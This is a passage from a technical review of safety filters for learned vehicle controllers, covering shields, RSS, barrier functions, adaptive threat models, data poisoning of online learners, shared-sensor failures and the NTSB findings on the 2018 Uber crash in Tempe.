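The drawback is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains. With 100 values for each quantity, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 cells. A grid over one car's position, heading and speed has 100 million. Adding one pedestrian's position brings the total to a trillion, or 4 terabytes at four bytes per cell. Developers therefore usually solve small versions of the problem in advance and store the answer. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability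 Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver meant to run on a graphics processor during operation, where it would compete with perception software for the same kind of chip.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The opponent in a reachability game is as hostile as its limits allow. Human drivers expect less hostility from each other, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns that expectation into rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that nobody can prove a car safe by mileage alone, because showing a fatality rate of one in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again.

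RSS is a formal reading of the duty of care in tort law, the duty to act with reasonable care towards others. It starts from five rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". For two cars in one lane, the rear car at speed *v_r* must keep at least this distance from the front car at speed *v_f*:

*d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·A·ρ² + (v_r + A·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)*,

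or zero if the result is negative. Here *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *A* the most it may accelerate during that time, *b* the least it will then brake, and *B* the hardest that the front car will brake. When the gap is shorter, the rear car may go on accelerating by up to *A* for the time *ρ*, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. Used as a filter, RSS thus caps the acceleration. With several cars around, the filter takes the lowest cap.

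The formula extends the earlier textbook calculation to allow for the rear car accelerating when the danger begins. At 50 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *b* = 5, *B* = 10 and *A* = 2 m/s², this increases the safe gap from about 17 to 20 metres.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one assumes that the front car does not reverse and never brakes harder than *B*. If every road user keeps to the assumptions and responds as the rules require, no accidents happen, an outcome that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia. Their goal is a car that never causes an accident, but they do not claim that an RSS car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent them from driving into it.

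A car can be in a collision it did not cause. In the earlier motorway example, a truck 30 m behind ran into a braking car. With the same figures, and assuming the truck does not accelerate, the RSS formula requires a gap of about 48 m, so the truck driver is responsible for the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately leave out a duty to speed up when a vehicle approaches from behind, because it could contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead. With both duties, a filter would have to consider all the vehicles together instead of one at a time.

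The main objection to RSS is that its safety depends on the chosen parameters, and values that are safe enough may be too cautious to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A higher *B* covers harder braking by the car ahead but lengthens the gap, and if *B* is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. In the 50 km/h example, the gap would then be 29 m, and a lane of 4.5-metre cars would carry about 1,500 cars an hour instead of 2,100.

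They reply that regulators should set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for robotic cars. This settles who is at fault when a driver brakes harder than *B*, and manufacturers don't each have to choose their own compromise between safety and convenience, but drivers can still brake that hard. Defensible values can also differ widely, as the Aachen measurements and the German rules did.

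Other researchers have checked the logic of RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the longitudinal rule collision-free with a theorem prover, software that verifies every step of a proof, and converts the verified model into code while preserving the proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the rules as obligations and permissions, such as a duty to avoid aggressive driving, so that a program can work out what follows from them. Neither method can show that RSS's assumptions about other drivers are true.

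### What "guaranteed" covers

All these safety guarantees hold only if the vehicle starts in the safe set, the world behaves as the model allows, and the actuators carry out the filter's commands.

A shield only has to work in environments that fit its abstraction. If it observes something the abstraction ruled out, the game used to construct the shield counts this as a win for the system, and every action from then on counts as safe. If the water pressure rose and the tank filled at 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres would take the tank to 102, even though the shield had followed its rules throughout. In a car, the shield's permission is least reliable after a surprise like this, so the surprise ought to trigger the backup controller.

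Suppose, in the barrier example, that the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², while the filter still assumes 6 m/s² and the learned controller always accelerates as much as the filter permits. With *α* = 0.5, after about 2.3 seconds the filter commands more braking than the car can deliver. The car has slowed to 12.4 m/s by then, and it stops about 2 m short of the lorry. With *α* = 1, this happens sooner, at 17 m/s, and the car hits the lorry at about 7 m/s. The theorem covers neither case, because both violate its assumption about braking. The more cautious setting happened to leave enough room for this error, but a slightly larger error would have caused a collision.

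Barrier functions tolerate some error. If a small error pushes *h* below zero, the condition *ḣ ≥ −α(h)* requires *h* to rise again, so the filter moves the system back towards the safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) develops this into a formal result about model errors. This doesn't help the car and the lorry, because in their case the filter requires braking harder than *b* when *h* is negative.

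A predictive filter can fail more abruptly, because a small deviation may leave it with no plan that meets all the conditions. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation problem that allows constraint violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, and it leads the system back to states where the original filter works. The method lets the system recover from a violation but does not prevent one.

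Vehicle models are also simplified on purpose. *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (2025) states the barrier theorem for a reduced-order model, which has fewer variables than the real machine. A proof for a car modelled as a point on a line does not cover tyres that lock or a trailer that swings out.

### What filtering costs

The filters do their computing at different times:

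| Mechanism | Before the drive | In each cycle | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Solve the game | Look up the allowed actions | Number of states |
| Barrier function | Find and prove *h* | Solve a small optimisation problem | Number of obstacles and limits |
| Predictive filter | Choose the terminal set | Plan a whole trajectory | Length of the horizon |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Compute *V* on a grid | Look up *V* and its slope | Number of quantities in the state |

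Shields are fast at run time. Heck and colleagues measured 700 to 1,800 decisions a second for their online shield, including the simulator's work, on models with 15 to about 87,000 states. The slowest rate works out to about 1.4 ms per decision. Classical shields made 2,200 to 2,900 decisions a second.

Their experiments also show how often a shield intervenes. In one, a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety ended up in a bad state, such as a crash, in 24% of runs, above the 20% limit. The classical shield eliminated the risk but allowed only 21% of the drone's choices. A δ-shield allowed every choice and left the risk at 24%. The new online shield allowed 54% of the choices and kept the risk to 16%.

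When the limit was 1%, the online shield accepted 21.4% of the choices, hardly more than the classical shield did. A road vehicle would need a limit far below 1%, so on this evidence a probabilistic shield might give a learned driver little more freedom than a classical one.

A filter can also keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from reaching its destination. For example, a filter that makes the smallest possible change to each command may stop a car behind a parked van instead of steering round it, and the car may then stay there. This problem is known for barrier functions, as the title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) indicates. An asymptotically stable equilibrium is a state that the system settles into and returns to after a small push.

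Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, compared two predictive safety filters in simulated parking. The combined policy assigned weights to four learned policies, each of which headed for a different parking space. The standard filter corrected only the policy with the highest weight, while Jun and Joa's filter searched for the safe trajectory most likely under all four together. They ran 50 scenarios with a wall blocking the favoured spaces and 50 without it.

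No filter allowed a collision. With the wall in place, the car never reached a space under the standard filter because it stopped near the wall and stayed there. Without the wall, it parked in all 50 scenarios when the standard filter planned two seconds ahead, and in none when the filter planned one second ahead. With the new filter, the car parked in 197 of 200 runs across both layouts and both planning horizons. Its total reward was still 31 to 38% lower than with the unfiltered policy, but Jun and Joa measured the unfiltered policy in an empty car park, so part of the gap came from the obstacles.

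The new filter took about 80 ms per step on a fast desktop processor running eight scenarios at once, leaving only about 20 ms of the 100 ms cycle. An alternative that filtered all four policies separately took 237 ms with the wall and 351 ms without it, which is too slow for real-time driving.

The absence of collisions is partly due to the simulated car, whose speed jumped to the commanded value at the next step. It could stop from 3 m/s in 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 30 m/s², which is about three times what a road car can manage on dry tarmac. All the obstacles were also stationary. Jun and Joa acknowledge that their filter does not guarantee recursive feasibility, so a car with real brakes could reach a state from which the filter finds no safe plan.

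## Updating the threat model that a shield relies on

A car can also lose its last safe plan while driving exactly as intended, because the threat model behind its shield has changed. This is the hardest case for separation. The learner supplies only a number, such as the fastest a pedestrian might walk, and proposes no steering or braking. But the shield uses that number to work out which commands are safe, so the learner affects the brakes through the shield, which was supposed to stay fixed.

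### A pedestrian three metres from the lane

A car 5 m long is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its front is 8 m from the point where a pedestrian's path would cross the lane, and the pedestrian is 3 m from the lane. The threat model caps walking speed at 1.5 m/s. The back of the car clears the crossing point after 13 m, or 1.3 s, and the pedestrian needs at least 2 s to get there, so the shield lets the car drive on.

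At that moment the learner raises the cap on pedestrian speed to 2.5 m/s, because people at this junction have been hurrying to catch a bus. The pedestrian could now reach the car's path in 1.2 s, when the last metre of the car would still be in the way. Stopping at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 m, and the car has only 8 m. The shield can certify neither passing nor stopping, so the update has put the car outside its safe set, even if the new cap is accurate.

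The same arithmetic gives the distances at which a car at 10 m/s has this problem. The last row uses the highest jaywalking speed from one source in IEEE's review.

| Cap on walking speed | Pedestrian's earliest arrival | Car can pass from | Car can stop from | Car can do neither from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.0 s | 15 m or less | 8.3 m or more | no distance |
| 2.5 m/s | 1.2 s | 7 m or less | 8.3 m or more | 7 to 8.3 m |
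| 4.6 m/s | 0.65 s | 1.5 m or less | 8.3 m or more | 1.5 to 8.3 m |

After an update, the theorems behind shields and barriers still hold, but only for the original model. The car therefore has to establish safety under the new model, starting from its current state.

Rejecting the update would not remove the danger, because if people at this junction do hurry, the danger was there before the learner detected it. The car can still slow to 2 m/s by the crossing point if it brakes at 6 m/s², or stop before that point if it brakes at just over 6.25 m/s². The designers therefore need a shield that can use a new number immediately, and a way to keep cars out of the uncertified band when the number arrives.

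### Reachable sets computed in advance

Changing the cap changes the safe set, and computing a new one with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually takes far longer than a control cycle. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) treat each quantity that might change as an extra state variable that stays constant as the vehicle moves, and solve the enlarged problem once, in advance. On the road, the vehicle looks up the safe set for the current value. A grid that included the extra variables would be far too large, so a neural network called DeepReach learns the solution instead.

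One of their simulations resembles the pedestrian problem. One vehicle is being chased by another when a fault halves the fleeing vehicle's maximum turning rate, from 5 to 2.5 radians a second. This enlarges the unsafe set, and the fleeing vehicle is now inside it. The version that looked up the new set immediately took the best avoiding action and narrowly escaped, though its escape also depended on the fault ending in time. The version that used the old set kept heading for its goal, reacted too late and collided. Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for their sets, because the network only approximates the solution, and they have not tested the method on hardware.

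*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* uses the same method to raise or lower β, the confidence in a model of human behaviour, after each observed action. The model is a neural network that predicts how another driver will steer and accelerate, and the system divides the variance of its prediction by β, which ranges from 1 down to 0.03. The enlarged problem has 14 quantities, while grid methods can mostly handle no more than six. Checking for a collision with the other car's possible positions over the next three seconds took 3.7 milliseconds on average.

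The paper reports two scenes, based on recorded traffic, in which a simulated car approaches a junction at 21 m/s. In one, a driver stopped in the right-hand lane begins a U-turn that the network did not expect. With the confidence estimate, the car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and braked to a stop at 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 m, braked at 10 m/s² and still collided. In the other scene, where a driver ran a stop sign, the car detected the danger at 48 m with the estimate and at 6 m without it.

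The confidence estimate has to fall quickly, and Bayes' rule alone does not ensure this. After a long spell of ordinary driving, the belief in low confidence might be one in a million. If each surprise is ten times as likely under low confidence, it multiplies the odds by ten, so reaching even odds takes six surprises. The paper therefore mixes a little of the starting belief, 50% for each value, back in at every step. If the mixture is 5%, the belief in low confidence never starts a step below 2.5%, and two such surprises in a row raise it from there to about 74%.

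The two scenes are weak evidence of safety in general because the researchers picked them as rare cases in which the network would predict badly, and hand-tuned the lowest β on them. The calculation also covers fewer positions than the word "reachable" suggests. At full confidence, it includes only the middle 7.5% of the predicted probability for steering and for acceleration. At the lowest confidence, the band is 5.8 times as wide and includes about 41% of the original prediction. The resulting area is still large because the calculation lets the driver hold the most extreme value in the band for three seconds, but it does not account for a driver who swerves harder than the band allows.

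### Shields rebuilt from counts

Some shields use probabilities, which a vehicle can estimate by counting outcomes. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues did this for traffic lights in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020). Their shield could overrule a learned controller at a junction, balancing better traffic flow against interfering as little as possible. A monitor counted how the queues changed after each action, and at fixed intervals a program computed a new shield from the updated probabilities.

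*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety. The program turns the counts into a range for each probability, which narrows as it collects more data. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A "robust" shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" one uses the 10% figure and allows it. By default, the shield is robust and the program rebuilds it every 1,000 training episodes.

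They tested it on five small simulated tasks, repeating each configuration 100 times. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip at each of 100 steps. Without a shield, the learned behaviour was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it was never unsafe if the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the behaviour was again unsafe in 40.1% of episodes.

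Rebuilding the shield more often did not reliably make it safer. In a task where the agent has to get past a predator, rebuilding every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the unsafe rate from 4.5% to 9.7% and lowered the average reward from 5.27 to −10.74. In a task near a gravity well, the unsafe rate was 0% when the shield was rebuilt every 250 episodes and 8.2% when it was rebuilt every 2,000.

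The shield also affects the data it learns from. In a simulated aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, so the estimates for that route became precise. Routes the agent had hardly tried looked riskier, so the shield kept it on the mediocre one. The assertive car at the crossing had the same problem because it rarely observed what happened when it slowed.

Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent take a random action 5% of the time, including actions that the shield would block. A car that decides ten times a second would then take a random action every two seconds on average, so the method is better suited to simulation than to real roads.

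It also assumes that the surroundings do not change and that the list of possible events is complete. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pedestrians have waited at a kerb. A school then opens nearby, and from then on only half of pedestrians wait. After another 100 pedestrians, the count still gives a 91% chance of waiting. A count that gives old data less weight would adapt faster, but it would rest on less evidence.

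### One proof for every value the learner may supply

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the bounds in the proof as symbols. An engineer uses a theorem prover to prove once that the shield is safe for any values that are true bounds, and the learner supplies the values later.

The main example is a train that must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is *θu + φ*, where *u* is the command, *θ* describes how well the train responds and *φ* is a constant push. *θ* and *φ* are unknown at the start. The shield uses a lower bound on *θ* and an upper bound on *φ* to guarantee a braking rate of at least *θ_low·B − φ_high*, where *B* is the strongest braking command. The same formula works for a car. With *B* at 6 m/s², *θ_low* at 0.6 and *φ_high* at 0.2, the guaranteed braking is 3.4 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s takes 59 m. If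 measurements later improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 5.3 m/s² and the distance falls to 38 m.

The framework only allows designs in which better bounds enlarge the safe set, so learning can never move the vehicle from a safe state to an unsafe one. In the pedestrian example, this rules out the jump from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s, because a bound that is already true never has to rise. The shield would have to start with a speed cap high enough to cover every pedestrian and lower it as evidence came in.

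A pedestrian can change speed, so a bound that was true a second ago may be false now. Feng and colleagues handle a similar problem for a train on a track of unknown slope. They assume a limit on how fast the slope can change along the track, so a measured bound becomes weaker with every metre the train travels. The equivalent for a pedestrian would be a measured speed plus a limit on acceleration. If that limit is 2 m/s², a person standing still can cover 1.7 m in the 1.3 s that the car needs, and the car is allowed to pass. A person already walking towards the lane at 1.5 m/s can cover 3.6 m in that time, and the car is not allowed to pass.

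The proof requires measurement errors to follow a bell curve of known width. Its guarantee is probabilistic, because an unlucky series of measurements can produce a false bound. Feng and colleagues illustrate the framework with four case studies. The proof also assumes gradual change, which is its most doubtful assumption for a road, because grip can drop by more than half within a metre at the edge of an ice patch.

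### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, makes no assumption about how errors are distributed. At each step, the system makes a prediction and adds a margin wide enough to have covered a share *1 − α_t* of its past errors. It then observes the true value and updates

*α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)*,

where *err_t* is 1 if the true value fell outside the margin and 0 if not, *α* is the target miss rate, and *λ* sets how fast the margin adapts. With *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.05, each miss lowers *α_t* by 0.04, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. Misses and successes have to balance in the long run, so the miss rate settles at 20%, even if conditions change.

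After *T* steps, the miss rate differs from the target by at most *(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT)*, where *α₁* is the starting value. With the same settings and *α₁* at 0.2, this bound is 17/*T*. After 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps a second, the miss rate is between 18.3% and 21.7%. After 20 steps, longer than the pedestrian encounter lasts, the bound is 85 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing.

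The formula also does not determine when the misses occur. If the first 80 steps go well, *α_t* reaches 1 and the margin is at its smallest. In the worst case, the next 25 predictions can then all miss before the margin becomes wide enough to cover anything, even though the long-run rate would still be correct. At ten steps a second, that takes 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 25 m.

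Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the rule in a safety filter. A neural network estimates how safe each command is, and a margin based on its recent errors determines when the filter switches to a learned safe controller. They call the guarantee "soft" because it bounds only how often the network's safety estimate turns out lower than the filter allowed for. It doesn't cover collisions or the safe controller.

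In simulation, a car had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible among obstacles, and the researchers averaged the results over 25 runs. They counted a step as unsafe if the network's own safety value was below zero.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive filter, target miss rate 40% | 44.0 | 1.32 |
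| Adaptive filter, target miss rate 10% | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter was much safer than the fixed one by this measure, and the car reached about as many goals with either. Both filters reduced the number of goals reached by more than three quarters compared with using no filter.

### When the learned world model is wrong

Huriot and colleagues' filter learns from the gap between two of its own safety estimates. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that this works poorly when both estimates come from the same faulty model. Cao and Bansal study filters built on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. Their filter instead compares the predicted list with the one produced from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius around the next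 prediction, and the filter rates a command by the least safe point within that radius. The radius starts at its upper limit because no data exist yet.

In one test, a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Cao and Bansal's error measure rose sharply, and their filter steered the car away from an obstacle. With Huriot and colleagues' filter, the car crashed because the error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. A filter called UNISafe, which trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as danger, also failed because the networks were all wrong but agreed with each other.

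Cao and Bansal then made 480 runs with a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, and the researchers counted the failures each filter prevented. When they delayed the camera images by ten steps, about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs. Their filter took 40 ms of each 67 ms step, roughly twice as long as the others.

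The paper proves a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but does not claim a formal safety guarantee. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius on no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/*T* of the steps, where *T* is the number of steps in the run. For a ten-second run, that limit is 56%. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones used for calibration, but the filter's interventions can make them different. The filter reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it needs enough room to recover from the first mistake.

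### When caution stops the car

A designer could avoid all these updates by fixing the most cautious values permanently. The pedestrian example shows what that costs. A car at a steady speed *v* can still stop until it is *v²/2b* from the crossing point, where *b* is its braking. After that it has to get its whole length *L* past the point, which takes

*v/2b + L/v*

seconds. This is shortest at *v = √(2bL)*, where it equals *√(2L/b)*. With *b* = 6 m/s² and *L* = 5 m, the shortest time is 1.29 s, at 7.7 m/s. If a pedestrian stands 3 m from the lane and the cap is above 2.3 m/s, no steady speed is safe, and the car has to wait until the person moves away. Accelerating at 2 m/s² while passing raises this limit only to about 2.7 m/s.

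An adaptive rule based on a person's measured speed and limited acceleration lets the car pass someone standing still but stops it for someone walking towards the lane.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* that fixed barrier margins cause premature braking and excessive yielding at junctions without traffic lights. Their filter tightens its margin when the driving network is uncertain and relaxes it when the network is confident. They tested it only in simulation, where they report that it balanced safety and efficiency better than the methods they compared it with.

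When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model in tests with a simulated robot arm, UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe, had the fewest failures, but it kept triggering the safe controller until the arm stalled. Their own filter finished the task more often than any of the other methods, with far fewer failures than two of them. But it left more tasks unfinished than before the disturbance, because the ordinary controller had not been trained to continue after an intervention.

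These experiments do not show which signal should loosen a margin. Li and colleagues measure uncertainty partly by the disagreement among several networks. This kind of signal stayed low while Cao and Bansal's car was sliding, so a filter that loosens its margin whenever disagreement is low would have done so during the slide.

### What the learner may change

The learner should supply only named quantities, each within a range the designers have fixed, such as a cap on walking speed between 1.5 and 4.6 m/s. For every value in the range, the shield has a safe set from a calculation or proof made beforehand. New rules, new network weights for the shield and new types of object go through a release instead.

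The shield should immediately apply any update that makes its threat model more cautious. A warning that a pedestrian may move faster than assumed is useful only before the pedestrian arrives, and any delay leaves the car relying on a speed estimate that the system already has reason to distrust. The update may suddenly put the car outside its safe set, so the car needs a planned response, such as braking as hard as the road allows.

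Designers can make such moments rarer by adding a check just before the car passes its last chance to stop. At 10 m/s, that chance comes 8.3 m before the crossing point, and the car then needs 1.33 s to clear the crossing point. A pedestrian 3 m away can't get there before the car clears it if the cap on pedestrian speed is 2.25 m/s or less. If the cap is 1.5 m/s when the car commits, passing therefore remains safe if the cap rises to 2.25 m/s, but not if it rises to 2.5 m/s. To allow for 2.5 m/s, the car should continue only if the pedestrian is at least 3.3 m away, and slow down otherwise.

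Lowering a cap never puts a car outside its safe set, because it makes more states count as safe. The risk is that the lower cap is false, and evidence for it accumulates slowly. One person running into the road proves that people run there. If nobody runs in 299 crossings, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million crossings. Both figures assume that crossings are independent and conditions stay the same. Most of what a car sees on one street can therefore justify only small reductions in the cap.

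### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means feeding a learner data chosen to change its model in a way that benefits the attacker. This is easy to do to a car that learns on public streets, because anyone who walks past it can affect the data it learns from.

Attackers who want the car to be less careful can have people wait politely at one junction 30 times a day. After ten days they have 300 quiet crossings, enough for the 1% claim. Requiring data from many days, places and people makes this harder but does not prevent it. The floor of the range limits the damage. If it is 1.5 m/s, the attackers can at worst make the car behave as if its designers had chosen 1.5 m/s everywhere. The designers should therefore test the car with the cap at the floor, and accept that floor only if they would be willing to release the car with the cap permanently set there.

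Parametric proofs need the same protection. Their statistics cancel out random errors, but not the bias from an attacker who shifts every measurement the same way. More data would only tighten the bound around the wrong value. Mixing in the starting belief keeps the confidence estimate from becoming too certain, however long the attacker behaves predictably. Adaptive conformal inference in its basic form has no such safeguard, so an attacker can behave predictably until the margin shrinks and then do something unexpected.

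Attackers could also exploit the rule about adding caution at once. If someone sprints towards the kerb a few times and stops, the cap might rise to 4.6 m/s. A car could then keep a steady speed only when passing pedestrians at least 5.9 m from the lane, and on most streets the pavement is closer than that. A few people could bring every car on the street to a halt, or make one brake hard in front of a lorry.

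The increase should therefore apply only to the person or junction that caused it and expire after a set time. Expiry removes caution without new evidence, but it only returns the cap to the value that the designers had already approved. Lowering the cap below that value would still need the full evidence that the earlier rule requires.

This leaves a conflict that no choice of range can resolve. With a floor above 2.3 m/s, no attacker could make the car underestimate the speed of people who walk quickly, but the car could not drive steadily past somebody standing 3 m from the lane. With a floor of 1.5 m/s, it can pass, but the speed it assumes is too low for anyone who runs. Limiting people's assumed acceleration eases the conflict, because people cannot reach a run instantly, but it relies on the car measuring each person's current speed.

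## When the monitor and the learned system share the same sensors

Most of the monitors and shields described so far use a list of detected objects to work out which commands are safe. If the learned controller uses the same list, neither the controller nor the shield can respond to a pedestrian who is missing from it. The controller might propose holding 50 km/h, and the shield would allow it because the list shows nothing in the way. The shield's safety proof is still correct, because it covers only the objects in the threat model.

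A small fixed monitor can keep the vehicle safe only if it can find hazards that the learned system has missed. When one fault or condition defeats two safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The cause may be an error in a shared object list, dirt on a shared camera, fog, or a labelling mistake in data used to train both systems.

### What a small overlap costs

Suppose two channels each miss 1 hazard in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 1 time in 100 million. If 1% of each channel's misses are shared, both miss the same hazard about 1 time in a million, or 100 times as often. Halving all the other misses would barely change this, because nearly all the joint misses come from the shared 1%.

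Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include this effect in a formula for three subsystems that vote. If each misses at most a fraction *p* of hazards, the majority misses at most *3cp²*, where *c* is 1 for independent subsystems and grows as their errors coincide more often. In the example above, *c* is 100.

The channels can miss the same hazard even if they have no fault in common. Suppose each channel misses hazards only on dark, wet nights, which account for 1% of encounters, and misses 1 hazard in 100 on those nights. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 1 in 10,000. Even if the channels miss independently of each other on those nights, both will miss the same hazard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters then, or 1 in a million overall.

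*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind BMW's first level 3 car, which drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h but may ask the driver to take over. In a simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the small sample, the method adds one miss and one detection to each sensor's count, which gives miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the whole voting system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same figure.

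The hundredfold reduction in test data comes entirely from assuming independence. If the vote never failed in those 1,000 encounters, applying the same estimate directly to the vote gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,002, about 90 times worse than the figure that assumes independence. A thousand encounters are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth.

Werling and colleagues treat independence as a starting point. Because the sensors' performance depends strongly on the scene, they estimate miss rates separately for each hazardous scenario, such as a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane. They stage rare scenes on a test track, and they keep even weak influences in the model if these affect several channels. They also consider effects beyond perception. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance.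 This process can uncover many shared causes, but only those that someone thought to test or that turned up in the data.

Online learning can add shared causes of failure after testing ends. Suppose a camera network learns on the road, using the lidar channel's detections as its training labels. Where the lidar misses somebody in dark clothing, the label marks the road as empty, and the camera network learns to do the same. If this raises the proportion of misses shared by both channels from 1% to 10%, the rate at which both miss rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. Each channel's own miss rate could stay the same, so testing the channels one at a time would not reveal the problem.

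### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was about 107 m away, travelling at 71 km/h, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 28 m. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two, and later settled on a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

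Each time the software reclassified her, the path predictor also ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared. When her classification stayed the same for a moment, the predictor expected her to travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. The sensors recorded her positions as she crossed, but the software repeatedly discarded this evidence that she was crossing.

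The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its limit. When avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, as it did here, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

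When the one-second delay ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the severity of a crash. The car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the danger would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h.

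The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the real car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed.

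The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Uber had relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. People watch a system less closely the longer it drives without trouble, so a human backup is not an independent channel either.

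In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian. A second program using the same sensor data could have ignored how the driving software labelled her and checked only whether something was moving towards the car's lane. It might have braked seconds earlier. Separate sensors matter more when the shared ones miss the hazard. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a crash was unavoidable. It also left Volvo's emergency braking system available.

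### Doers, checkers and fallbacks

In the doer/checker pattern, a complex doer proposes a trajectory and a simpler checker decides whether the car may follow it. The switching works much as in Simplex, but the important question here is how the checker perceives the road. In *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) define diverse redundancy as using different approaches or algorithms for the whole path from sensing to actuation. A checker that recalculates stopping distances from the doer's object list does not meet this definition, because it relies on the doer's perception.

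When a checker can only reject trajectories, a rejection leaves the car without one, so some designs add a fallback channel that supplies an alternative. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a design with two channels that can each drive the car. The fallback channel includes sensors and its own control computer. This design relies on each channel to diagnose its own faults. Self-diagnosis can find a dead camera, but it misses a network's failure to detect a pedestrian because that error doesn't register as a fault.

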